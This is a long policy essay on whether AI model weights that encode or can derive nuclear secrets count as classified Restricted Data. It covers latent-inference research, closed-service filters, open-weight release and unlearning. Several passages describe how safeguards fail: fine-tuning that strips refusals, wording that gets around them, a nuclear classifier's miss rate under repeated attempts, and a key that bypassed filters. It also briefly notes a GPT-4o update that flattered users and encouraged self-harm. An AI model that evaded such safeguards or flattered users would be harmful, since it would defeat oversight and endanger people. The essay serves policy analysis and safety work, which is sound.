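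It is uncertain how well the physicists did. One of them recalled a senior colleague saying the weapon's explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is sceptical. Livermore's own calculations, which used computer codes the physicists did not have, disagreed with some of their numbers, and the reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Most of the evaluation is redacted. The physicists were also unusually able. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the final report, put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

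Zhang and Henderson wrote in October 2025 that models would become more likely to trigger the Atomic Energy Act as they approached the ability of an undergraduate like Phillips. Leading models are now well past undergraduate physics, so the Livermore physicists are probably the better comparison.

### Models that join scattered facts

Researchers have tested whether a model can learn a fact that its training data only implies. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on text that gave the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. After training, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

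Treutlein and colleagues got similar results with other puzzles. Models trained only on single flips of a coin could report whether it was biased, and models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could often define the function. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

A developer could therefore delete every sentence that states a secret from the training data and still produce weights that contain it. In the Paris experiment, the inference happened during training, and the weights retained the result. For classification purposes, that result is much like a memorised fact, and a tester could look for it with the same comparison of true and false answers.

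Other inferences happen only when someone uses the model. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught models pairs of invented facts, such as the name of a person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models could link them if they wrote out the steps, but not if they had to answer immediately. They could sometimes answer immediately when one fact was real and familiar from earlier training.

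The weights in that experiment held both facts, but the model could not produce the conclusion until it wrote out an intermediate step. This is evidence against the claim that weights always contain whatever follows from the facts they store.

The tasks in both studies are far easier than designing a weapon, which would take many steps and considerable judgement about which facts matter. The models tested are also older and weaker than the current leaders. Many newer models routinely write long working notes before they answer, so a failure to link facts without such notes is weak evidence of what they can eventually output.

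### Where a derived secret exists

A secret that a model derives could be said to exist already in the weights, to come into existence when the model writes it, or to belong to the whole system of model, tools and user.

#### In the weights

Officials have classified objects because of what an analyst could learn from them. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes radar-absorbing tiles that were classified "Confidential", apparently because laboratory analysis could have revealed how they responded to radar. That information was not written on the tiles. By June 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap, which was awkward to destroy because melted tile would have stuck to the furnace and made the furnace classified too.

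The same report gives an opposite example. A Navy lawyer testified in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of a special ship paint and defy them to copy it "within any reasonable time", but he still thought a patent application explaining the paint would deserve a secrecy order. The paint in some sense contained the information, but extracting it was too hard for that to matter.

Neither the tiles nor the paint involved Restricted Data, but they support the idea that an object can carry a secret nobody has written down, and that practical effort matters. However, a laboratory that analyses a tile measures a property of that tile, whereas a model that works through a physics problem may reach a result that was never a property of its weights. The tiles are a better analogy for weights that already favour the secret answer, as in the Paris experiment.

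#### In the output

If the secret exists only once the model writes it, the law can treat the model much like a scientist, whose memory it does not classify. This view also fits the experiment with invented facts, where the model produced the conclusion only after writing out the steps.

The view that a secret comes into existence when a model produces it is less convincing when the model gives everyone the same answer. If 10,000 people ask one short question and nearly all get the same secret, it seems artificial to say that the secret was created 10,000 separate times. Working notes are another difficulty. A model could write the secret in notes that the user never sees and then refuse to answer, and those notes would be classified matter on the developer's servers even though no person had read them.

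#### In the whole system

Zhang and Henderson want government safety evaluations to cover AI systems that can do scientific research on their own and might use tools to reconstruct nuclear secrets. Such a system might search the literature, write simulation programs, run them and correct its mistakes. The weights would supply only part of the result, as Morland's background knowledge did.

This is probably the most accurate account of how a difficult derivation happens. The Livermore physicists needed a library and a computer as well as their training, and Warren emphasised that Morland had to ask the right questions. But it is a poor basis for classification, because an official has to protect a particular file or document, and each part of the system might be harmless on its own.

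A tester could judge how much the weights contributed by repeating the task with one part changed. If an expert does equally well with a much weaker model, the stronger model's weights added little. If a novice with no tools gets the secret from a single question, the weights supplied nearly everything.

### Would every good physics model be secret?

The strongest objection to treating derived secrets as contained in the weights is that every capable physics model would eventually be classified. Nuclear weapons obey the same physical laws as everything else, so a model that is good enough at physics could in principle derive some Restricted Data from ordinary textbooks. Removing nuclear documents from the training data would not prevent this, because the model would not need them. A tutoring company might then need security clearances for its engineers if its model became capable enough at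 physics.

That would be hard to reconcile with the regulations' presumption that basic physics is unclassified. In 1945, the officials who prepared the first public history of the bomb project counted others' ability to deduce information as a reason to release it. If public knowledge already contained everything that follows from it, the encyclopaedia article that Postol cited would have been Restricted Data too.

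One reply is to classify a model only if deriving the information takes little time or expertise. A model that answered a novice in a minute would be classified, while one that needed a month of expert guidance would not. This helps with today's borderline cases, but better models and cheaper computing keep reducing the effort any given derivation takes, so a fixed limit would cover a growing number of general models each year.

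A defender could also accept the conclusion and argue that perhaps the government should control any model that would give anyone a working weapon secret, whatever its developer intended. This argument has some merit, but it supports regulating dangerous abilities. Restricted Data is a category of information, and Congress has not extended it to the ability to produce information. Livermore's physicists had that ability, and the government classified only what they wrote.

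The narrower premise proposed earlier for Zhang and Henderson's argument has the same weakness, because an excellent general physics model might reveal a secret to outsiders by working it out entirely from scratch. The premise must also require that the weights already favour the secret answer before the model reasons through the problem.

A tester could check whether a model stores a value or derives it when prompted by asking for an immediate answer, without intermediate calculation. If the model assigns the true value a much higher probability than the alternatives, the weights probably contain it, whether the model memorised it or inferred it during training. If the true value emerges only after pages of calculation, classifying the output would make more sense.

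The dividing line would still shift over time. A more capable model may work through internally the steps an older one had to write out, so the same secret could move from the output into the weights without anyone adding nuclear text to the training data. The condition weakens the objection but does not remove it, and it would also exclude the most worrying open models from the category if they derived everything afresh. Controlling those models would take a different law.

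### Wrong and unverified answers

A derived answer can easily be wrong. Suppose a design depends on 20 facts, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

About one answer in eight is fully correct, and the average answer contains two errors. A user who cannot check the facts does not know which answers are correct or where the errors are.

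Repeating a question can help. The last column of this table is for a user who asks for each fact five times and takes the majority answer.

| Chance that each fact is right | All 20 right in one answer | All 20 right by majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 30% |
| 90% | 12% | 84% |
| 95% | 36% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% | Over 99.9% |

Repetition works this well only if the errors are independent, and they often aren't. A model that learned a common mistake will probably repeat it every time. If two of the 20 facts are such mistakes, repetition won't produce a correct set, and the consistent answers may give the user false confidence. Still, the table shows that errors offer less protection as models improve. Raising the accuracy of each fact from 90% to 99% makes it nearly seven times as likely that all 20 facts are right.

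The law is unclear on whether wrong information can be Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act's definition does not mention accuracy. A false statement is not a fact and hardly counts as knowledge, but it could be "data", a word that both the Act and the department's regulations use.

Morland later learned that important parts of his explanation in *The Progressive* were wrong, including some that the government had tried to suppress. The magazine printed a full page of corrections a month after the article. During the court case, the department's classification specialist had restated the disputed ideas in vaguer terms that were closer to the truth. An account can therefore reveal a correct general idea even if its details are wrong, which gives officials a reason to classify it.

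The government was less consistent about other people's errors. In June 1979 it dismissed published articles about the bomb as a "literature of speculation", too disjointed to reveal anything. In September it declared Hansen's letter classified, although by Morland's account the letter contained several obvious errors. The government dropped the case once a newspaper had printed the letter.

A completely false statement should probably not count as Restricted Data, because it reveals no secret and would waste the time of a weapons programme that relied on it. But an answer can be useful without being entirely correct. If a model narrows a designer's 1,000 plausible options to ten that include the right one, the designer has learned a great deal. How much this helps depends on whether the designer can test ten options, which a state laboratory might do easily but a lone amateur probably could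 not.

Any official ruling on such answers could also reveal which ones were right. For this reason, Livermore's managers made the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give anything away. In an April 1979 letter to Senator John Glenn, which the department classified, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's court filings had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was basically correct, which outsiders could not have worked out from unclassified information.

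An AI developer could face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it sent the department 100 answers to one question about weapons, and the department ruled that only three were Restricted Data. Anyone who learned of the ruling would know which three to take seriously. The department could avoid this by protecting all 100, but it would then be treating 97 wrong answers as secrets.

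## Content filters, closed weights and open release

Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer can prevent a model from communicating nuclear secrets, only its outputs, and not its weights, might be born secret. This exception depends on how well the developer's safeguards work, including after someone downloads the weights, when most safeguards no longer work.

### Safeguards in a closed service

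In a typical closed service, a question about nuclear weapons meets several safeguards in turn:

1. The customer logs in, so the developer can link the question to an account. Some developers reserve certain abilities for customers they have vetted.
2. An input filter, usually an AI classifier, checks the question and can block it or send it to a weaker model.
3. The main model writes an answer or refuses. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and that tendency is stored in the weights.
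4. An output filter checks the answer before the customer sees it.
5. The developer looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and can ban an account.
6. If something gets through anyway, the developer can adjust the filters, change the model or withdraw it.

Account monitoring operates on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In September 2026 the company announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (PBS News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026).

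Developers can later loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update for a model that had treated too many harmless biology questions as dangerous. In testing, the service switched to a less capable model about 85% less often after the update.

Downloading the weights removes the user from nearly all of this:

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After someone downloads the weights |
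|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | They remain until someone trains them away |
| Input and output filters | In separate software | The developer can supply them, but the user can turn them off |
| Account monitoring | In the developer's records | None, because the developer sees no conversations |
| Later correction | On the developer's servers | It reaches only users who choose to install a new version |

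Trained refusals are the only safeguard in the table that comes with the file automatically, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research in March 2026 and found that fine-tuning could bring out harmful behaviour even in models that were relatively safe when released, whether the training data was harmless or chosen to cause trouble. Users have published thousands of text models that they fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome.

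Users can also weaken refusals by accident. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the European think tank CFG, describes research in which small, apparently harmless changes made models less safe, and standard tests often didn't detect this. As early as 2023, researchers deliberately removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without making the model less capable. *Public Safety*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report on open weights, cites that result.

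Safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users sometimes find wording that gets around the refusals, and some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. But the company can inspect the training data those customers send and stop a job that looks dangerous, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic built the best-documented filter for nuclear weapons questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the testing was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

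After a year of these tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Government staff wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

The agency could not share everything it knew and Anthropic had to protect its customers' data, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. Anthropic used examples from the agency to generate test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and the agency checked whether the scores matched the right labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

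In this preliminary test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Those percentages imply that weapons queries made up about 73% of the test. All the errors were missed weapons queries, so 5.2% of the weapons queries must equal 3.8% of all the prompts. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 concerned weapons and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

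Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. That error rate would matter in real use because almost everyone who asks about nuclear topics has an innocent reason. Suppose customers have a million harmless nuclear conversations and 100 dangerous ones. The classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and raise 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would be dangerous.

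Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the public announcement to 21 August 2025. By then the classifier was already monitoring a percentage of conversations with Claude as an experiment. It raised false alarms, including on conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic corrected these with a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well on real conversations but gave no error rates for them.

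The missed queries matter more for classification. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, 13 attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. They would also leave about a dozen flags on the account, so monitoring can make up for some of the filter's misses if somebody acts on the flags in time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because questions on a topic omitted from the list of warning signs might get through every time. But a missed question reveals a secret only if the model can produce it and does not refuse.

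A more basic limitation is that the classifier screens for dangerous conversations, which are not the same as conversations containing Restricted Data. Anthropic designed it to allow discussions of nuclear energy, which could include secrets about reactors. The classifier would also flag a detailed weapons question whose answer officials declassified decades ago. A filter that matched the legal category would need a list of what is still secret, and Anthropic could not hold that list without cleared staff and secure systems.

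Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other companies could build similar filters. Anthropic later listed the classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department in an announcement about working with the department on scientific research. Anthropic is not known to have published newer error rates. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes detailed tests on chemical and biological weapons but has no section on nuclear weapons.

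### The case for the filtering exception

The exception is intuitively appealing because a customer of a closed service receives only text. If the filters block every answer containing a secret, the customer learns no secrets from the service. If one answer gets through, officials can classify that transcript and the developer can correct the filter. Classifying the weights as well would require clearances and secure servers, even though the public has learned almost no secrets from the model.

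The alternative would also be hard to apply without shutting down ordinary businesses. A general-purpose model might contain a secret that nobody has ever asked it for. On a strict reading of the rules, its developer would have been mishandling classified matter since training ended, even though no outsider had learned the secret. The exception would let the government concentrate on actual disclosures.

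Zhang and Henderson write that the weights might escape classification if there were "some ability to prevent" the model from communicating secrets. Read literally, this wording would cover a developer who could filter the model but never did. They probably mean a filter that is in use and works reasonably well. But in the same post they call safeguards added after training "fairly porous", so it is uncertain how many closed models would qualify.

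### The case against it

The simplest objection is that restricting access to information does not declassify it, just as locking a paper in a safe does not declassify the paper. The government applies this principle to its own computers. The classified cloud that NNSA set up in June 2026 is open only to authorised users, presumably under stricter controls than any consumer chatbot has, but the Restricted Data stored in it is still Restricted Data.

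The order of events is also a problem. On Zhang and Henderson's account, weights become secret when training encodes the information in them, but developers usually add filters afterwards. The weights would then be born secret and lose that status when an engineer turned on a filter, although under the Energy Department's rules only an authorised official can declassify them. To avoid this, Zhang and Henderson would have to say that the developer's intention to filter the weights kept them from ever becoming secret, which would make classification depend on a company's plans.

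Anthropic's September 2026 models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, illustrate the difficulty. They have "identical model weights", but Fable 5.1 is on general release with stricter safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users in fields such as biology. A company could offer two similar products with a nuclear filter on only one. If the weights contained a secret, the exception would make the same file unclassified in one product and classified in the other. Adjusting the filter, as Anthropic did with its biology filter in August, could change the file's legal status without changing the weights.

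Filters also fail in ways that tests of their accuracy do not measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August risk report. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. Nobody noticed because a setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

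Anthropic later had another model search every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the practical harm seems to have been small. But the incident lasted 11 months at a company that puts unusual effort into safeguards, and Anthropic took it as a sign that other undiscovered failures were more likely. A classification rule that relied on a filter would have been wrong throughout that period, and neither the company nor the government would have known.

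Developers need unfiltered versions of a model to find out what it can do, and Anthropic's testers used a "helpful-only" version for this purpose, according to the system card. Outside organisations also test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company was building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running models with weaker protections. The Atomic Energy Act restricts what uncleared engineers and the public may learn, so a filter that covers only customers solves just part of the problem.

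The remaining worry is theft. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models, and for about two weeks that key would have given them access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. They did not take any weights. Anyone who stole the weights could do anything a user of an open-weight model can, including remove the refusals, and the developer could not stop them by banning their account.

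### Does "reveals" depend on who has access?

A defender of the exception can reply that a file of weights reveals nothing until someone runs it, whereas anyone who opens a safe can read the paper inside. Whether the weights reveal a secret therefore depends on who can run them and under what conditions. A good filter prevents customers from extracting the secret, but a stranger running the weights on their own laptop might recover all of it. This is probably the best defence of the exception. It explains why open and closed models should be treated differently, and it resembles the European Data Protection Board's approach to personal data.

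But the regulations also cover matter that only "contains" a secret. The defender would have to argue that "contains" has no separate meaning for a file nobody can read, and the experiments on memorised books make that argument difficult.

If the test does depend on access, it has to count everyone who has access, including engineers, contractors, outside testers and anyone with a realistic chance of stealing the file. An uncleared engineer with an unfiltered copy can learn as much as a member of the public who downloaded it. To qualify for the exception, a developer would have to restrict unfiltered use to cleared people, keep records of it, and protect the weights against foreign intelligence services, which is much of what the rules already require for classified matter.

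The exception is probably wrong as a reading of the current regulations, because access controls normally determine who may see information, not whether it is secret. It makes better sense as an enforcement policy. The Energy Department could decide that a developer who meets stated standards for filtering, staff access and security need not treat the weights as classified. The standards would need to include a maximum leak rate, because no filter stops everything, and regular tests by people who know the secrets.

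### Why nobody can recall an open release

Once a developer publishes weights, none of those conditions can apply. Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate the difference between closed and open releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic also switched off two closed models for everyone in June 2026, within hours of a government order.

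Removing an open-weight model from Hugging Face would make it harder to find, but it would not affect copies people already have. *Scientific American* could destroy its copies of Bethe's article in 1950 because it still had them. A developer does not know where most copies of its weights are, and many are in countries where an American order has no force.

Derivatives make the search harder. Users fine-tune open models, compress them to run on cheaper machines, and merge them with others. CFG counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025. If an original model contained a secret, some derivatives would probably retain it and others would have lost it, so an investigator would have to test each one. Casper and colleagues add that models often pass through several developers in different countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result.

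A derivative can also contain information that the original did not. Less than a month after researchers released Evo, a model trained on DNA, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about viruses that infect humans, according to a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security comment that NTIA quotes. A user could add nuclear information to a model whose developer had kept it out, and the user's version might then be classified matter although the developer's was not.

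The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but no one has to install it, and the people most interested in the secret would keep the old one. The developer also cannot protect released copies against new extraction methods. If researchers found a better way to recover memorised facts, the operator of a closed service could adjust its filters the same week, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could use the method immediately, even on a model released years earlier.

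Publicly recalling a released model could make matters worse, because the Energy Department would be telling every interested government which file to search for weapons information. Officials might reasonably say nothing, but then millions of people would unknowingly keep classified matter that had become impossible to control.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so delaying publication is a partial remedy. Casper and colleagues discuss staged releases, in which a developer first offers a model through a service it controls and publishes the weights later. If secrets turned up before publication, the developer could still try to contain them. Staged release works less well for a secret that can be recovered only after further training, because ordinary customers might never find it.

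### What open release is good for

A rule that kept weights secret would sacrifice substantial benefits of open release. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending sensitive information to another company. They can also adapt it to a particular job or compress it to save money. NTIA cites security tools built from open models, and points out that a company making a therapy chatbot can add safeguards that the original developer might not have thought of.

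Open release also helps outside researchers, because universities and non-profit groups can examine the weights without a developer's permission. Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, made independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones. Much of the research on memorised books also depended on having the weights. The Energy Department could test an open-weight model for nuclear information without telling the developer or anyone else what it was looking for.

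The economic benefits are probably large but hard to measure. CFG cites a 2024 estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. It also cites nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI on the software site GitHub that year, but cautions that there is little direct evidence about open-weight models.

### Measuring the added risk

Supporters of open release argue that regulators should count only the *marginal* risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with libraries, search engines and existing models. If a fact is in an encyclopaedia, a model that repeats it adds very little. NTIA used this approach in 2024 and found that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did.

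That finding is now out of date for at least some weapons. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judges that its latest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. NTIA had expected the position to change, and warned that future models might reveal information if developers trained them on confidential data or if the models became much better at multi-step reasoning.

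NTIA also noted that information may not be the main obstacle to building a weapon. This seems especially true of nuclear weapons, because an amateur with a perfect design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to get. A state that already had the material could gain more from the same information. The marginal risk of releasing a model therefore depends on who is likely to use it.

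The comparison also depends on the starting point. Suppose each of ten new open-weight models reduces the work of designing a weapon by 10% compared with the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, but together the ten releases reduce the work to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of what it was. Because nobody can recall the earlier models, every release permanently lowers the starting point for the next. Regulators could instead compare each model with what was available on a fixed date, or assess several releases together, but then the last developer would bear the consequences of what its competitors had already published.

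The marginal-risk argument rests largely on competition between developers. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If a closed model can derive a secret from ordinary physics, an open one may well be able to do so a year later, so withholding the closed model's weights would delay access to the secret by only that long. The argument is weaker when a model has memorised a secret from a rare leaked document. Competitors' models that were never trained on the document would not necessarily be able to reproduce the secret, so publishing the weights could add a risk that would not otherwise exist.

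The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data does not mention harm or whether the information is already available, so it leaves little room for this reasoning in deciding what is secret. Marginal risk matters more when officials decide what to declassify, because they must judge whether release would create an "undue risk" to defence and security. If anyone could already get the same fact from several open-weight models, continuing to protect it would achieve little, but declassifying it would confirm that the models' answer was correct.

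## Taking nuclear information out of the weights

If a file of weights contains Restricted Data, the obvious remedy is to remove that data. The Energy Department's rules allow for this. Under the definitions in LegalFix's *§ 1045.30*, a commercial copy of the regulation, an authority declassifies matter by determining that it "no longer contains or reveals classified information". An official can black out the secret passages in a paper report and read the rest to check that nothing secret remains. Nobody can check a model's weights by reading them, so the evidence has to come from how developers trained the model and how it behaves in tests.

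Developers can filter nuclear information out of the training data, train a finished model to lose it (unlearning), or confine it to chosen weights during training and then delete those weights (localisation). If filtering works, the weights never contained the secret information and there is nothing to declassify. With unlearning and localisation, the weights may contain that information before it is removed, so an authorised official would have to approve declassifying the result.

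### What it means for a fact to be gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would happen if the fact were different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dated from 1949, where a developer trained the same model and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning works, nobody could tell from the weights which world they came from. In symbols:

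I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. The answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit. If an analyst who studied the weights could guess the answer to such a question correctly 75% of the time, the weights would still hold at least 0.19 bits about it. Blacking out a number on a page meets the standard if the black box is always the same size, because the page then looks the same whatever the number was.

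Deeb and Roger limit this definition to facts that nobody could practically guess. That is a problem for nuclear secrets that follow from physics, because the physics allows only one answer. The definition doesn't help with a value that a capable model could derive.

Other researchers compare the model with one that never saw the documents. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls unlearning "exact" if the result is statistically indistinguishable from a model retrained without them. According to the survey, this is infeasible for large models. One method reduces the retraining needed by splitting up the training data and saving intermediate versions of the model, but it still requires too much computation at that scale. Any saved version that had already learned a nuclear secret might also be classified. Exact unlearning also removes only the influence of the chosen documents,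 so the retrained model can still learn a secret figure if another web page in its training data states it.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could keep hazardous biology out of an open-weight model. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their full filter had two stages:

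1. Software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed at this stage.
2. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous, while letting ordinary biology through.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught.

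The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required judging each possible answer separately, with no loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid some of those safeguards but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

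Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect the training text to be harder to get. The biology dataset and its companion datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. The difficulty of getting the text is a more convincing defence for nuclear secrets than for biology, because anyone who has to train a model on documents containing a secret to make it state that secret already has it.

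Anthropic has also tried filtering out nuclear text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions was 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for unfiltered models. Guessing would score 25%, so the lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, leaving two-thirds of the measured knowledge. Scores on prose, coding and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The hazardous questions came from WMDP, a benchmark that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the experiment did not measure how much nuclear knowledge remained.

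The same researchers found that a filter can perform better in tests than in use. Their most accurate classifier took too much compute to run on every document, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a lighter classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data was slightly better at answering hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents they had used to test the classifiers were too unlike real training text.

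Filtering is also difficult because a harmless document can contain a hazardous sentence. OpenAI researchers found in 2019 that GPT-2 had learned some French from short quotations in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, removing it while trying to keep biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents was less effective, with the result matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models.

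A medical filter can still work if it misses some documents, but a single page that gets through could contain a whole nuclear secret. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier could catch 98% of hazardous documents, but then more than half of what it flagged was harmless. If the classifier missed the other 2%, a training set with 10,000 hazardous documents would keep 200 of them.

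Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data can durably remove an entire field of science but not a niche topic. Restricted Data is closer to a niche topic, since it consists of particular facts scattered through a field that is now largely unclassified. A cautious developer would therefore probably have to remove most text on nuclear weapons and a good deal on reactors and enrichment, but with a filter that broad, nobody at the company would need to know which facts are secret.

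With filtering, a cleared classification officer could also search the training data for known secrets, which nobody can do with weights. A search that found nothing would be good evidence that the model had not memorised those secrets from that data. But the search could miss a paraphrase, and it would not show whether the model had inferred a secret from harmless documents. Casper and colleagues list such inference as an open problem. Asking the company to delete a particular page would also reveal that the page mattered.

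### Unlearning

Retraining a large model on filtered data is very expensive, so a developer with a finished model would rather remove the information from it. *K-Bench* (2026), which compares thirteen unlearning methods, distinguishes those that change the weights from those that intervene only when someone runs the model, for example by altering the input. The second kind cannot help declassify the weights, however well it works, because it leaves the file unchanged.

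The simplest way to change the weights is to run training in reverse on the unwanted text, making it less likely, while continuing ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. Some developers instead train the model on wrong answers or on replies such as "I don't know". A method called RMU disrupts the model's internal signals whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject. After any of these changes, the model may fail questions on the subject either because the facts are gone or because it has stopped stating them.

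Deeb and Roger devised a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They collected unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and had a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and asked about another 157. Knowing the year of one event barely helps in guessing the year of another, so if the model got the other 157 right, those facts must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

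Most of the experiments used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Retraining brought accuracy on knowledge from the model's original training back to at least 88% of its level before unlearning, whichever unlearning method the researchers had used. Even when harsher unlearning had badly damaged the model's other knowledge, retraining recovered most of the years.

Unlearning worked better on random birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, while a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining. This could matter to a weapons laboratory that fine-tunes a commercial model on classified reports and later wants to release it. But the result comes from one artificial dataset, and the third method, RMU, left most of the birthdays recoverable.

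More recent work also finds that knowledge can remain hidden in a model after attempts to remove it. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass the standard tests and still reveal the targeted information when someone rephrases the question. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) recommends checking the model's internal signals as well as its answers, because a model may still process a fact internally when its answers omit it.

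A cleared official could run Deeb and Roger's test with real secrets by retraining the model on some of them and asking it about the rest. If the model stated the rest, unlearning had probably failed. A pass would be much weaker evidence that unlearning had worked because, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, a method could pass by hiding each fact in a different part of the model. A failure could also mislead, since nuclear facts are seldom independent and the model might work out the missing ones from those used in retraining. To account for this, the official would need a comparison model that had never held the secrets.

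Sampling adds further uncertainty. Suppose the official tests 300 secrets chosen at random and the model reveals none. If 1% of all the secrets were still recoverable, the chance of missing every one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The official could be fairly confident that less than 1% remained recoverable, but out of 10,000 secrets that could still be nearly 100.

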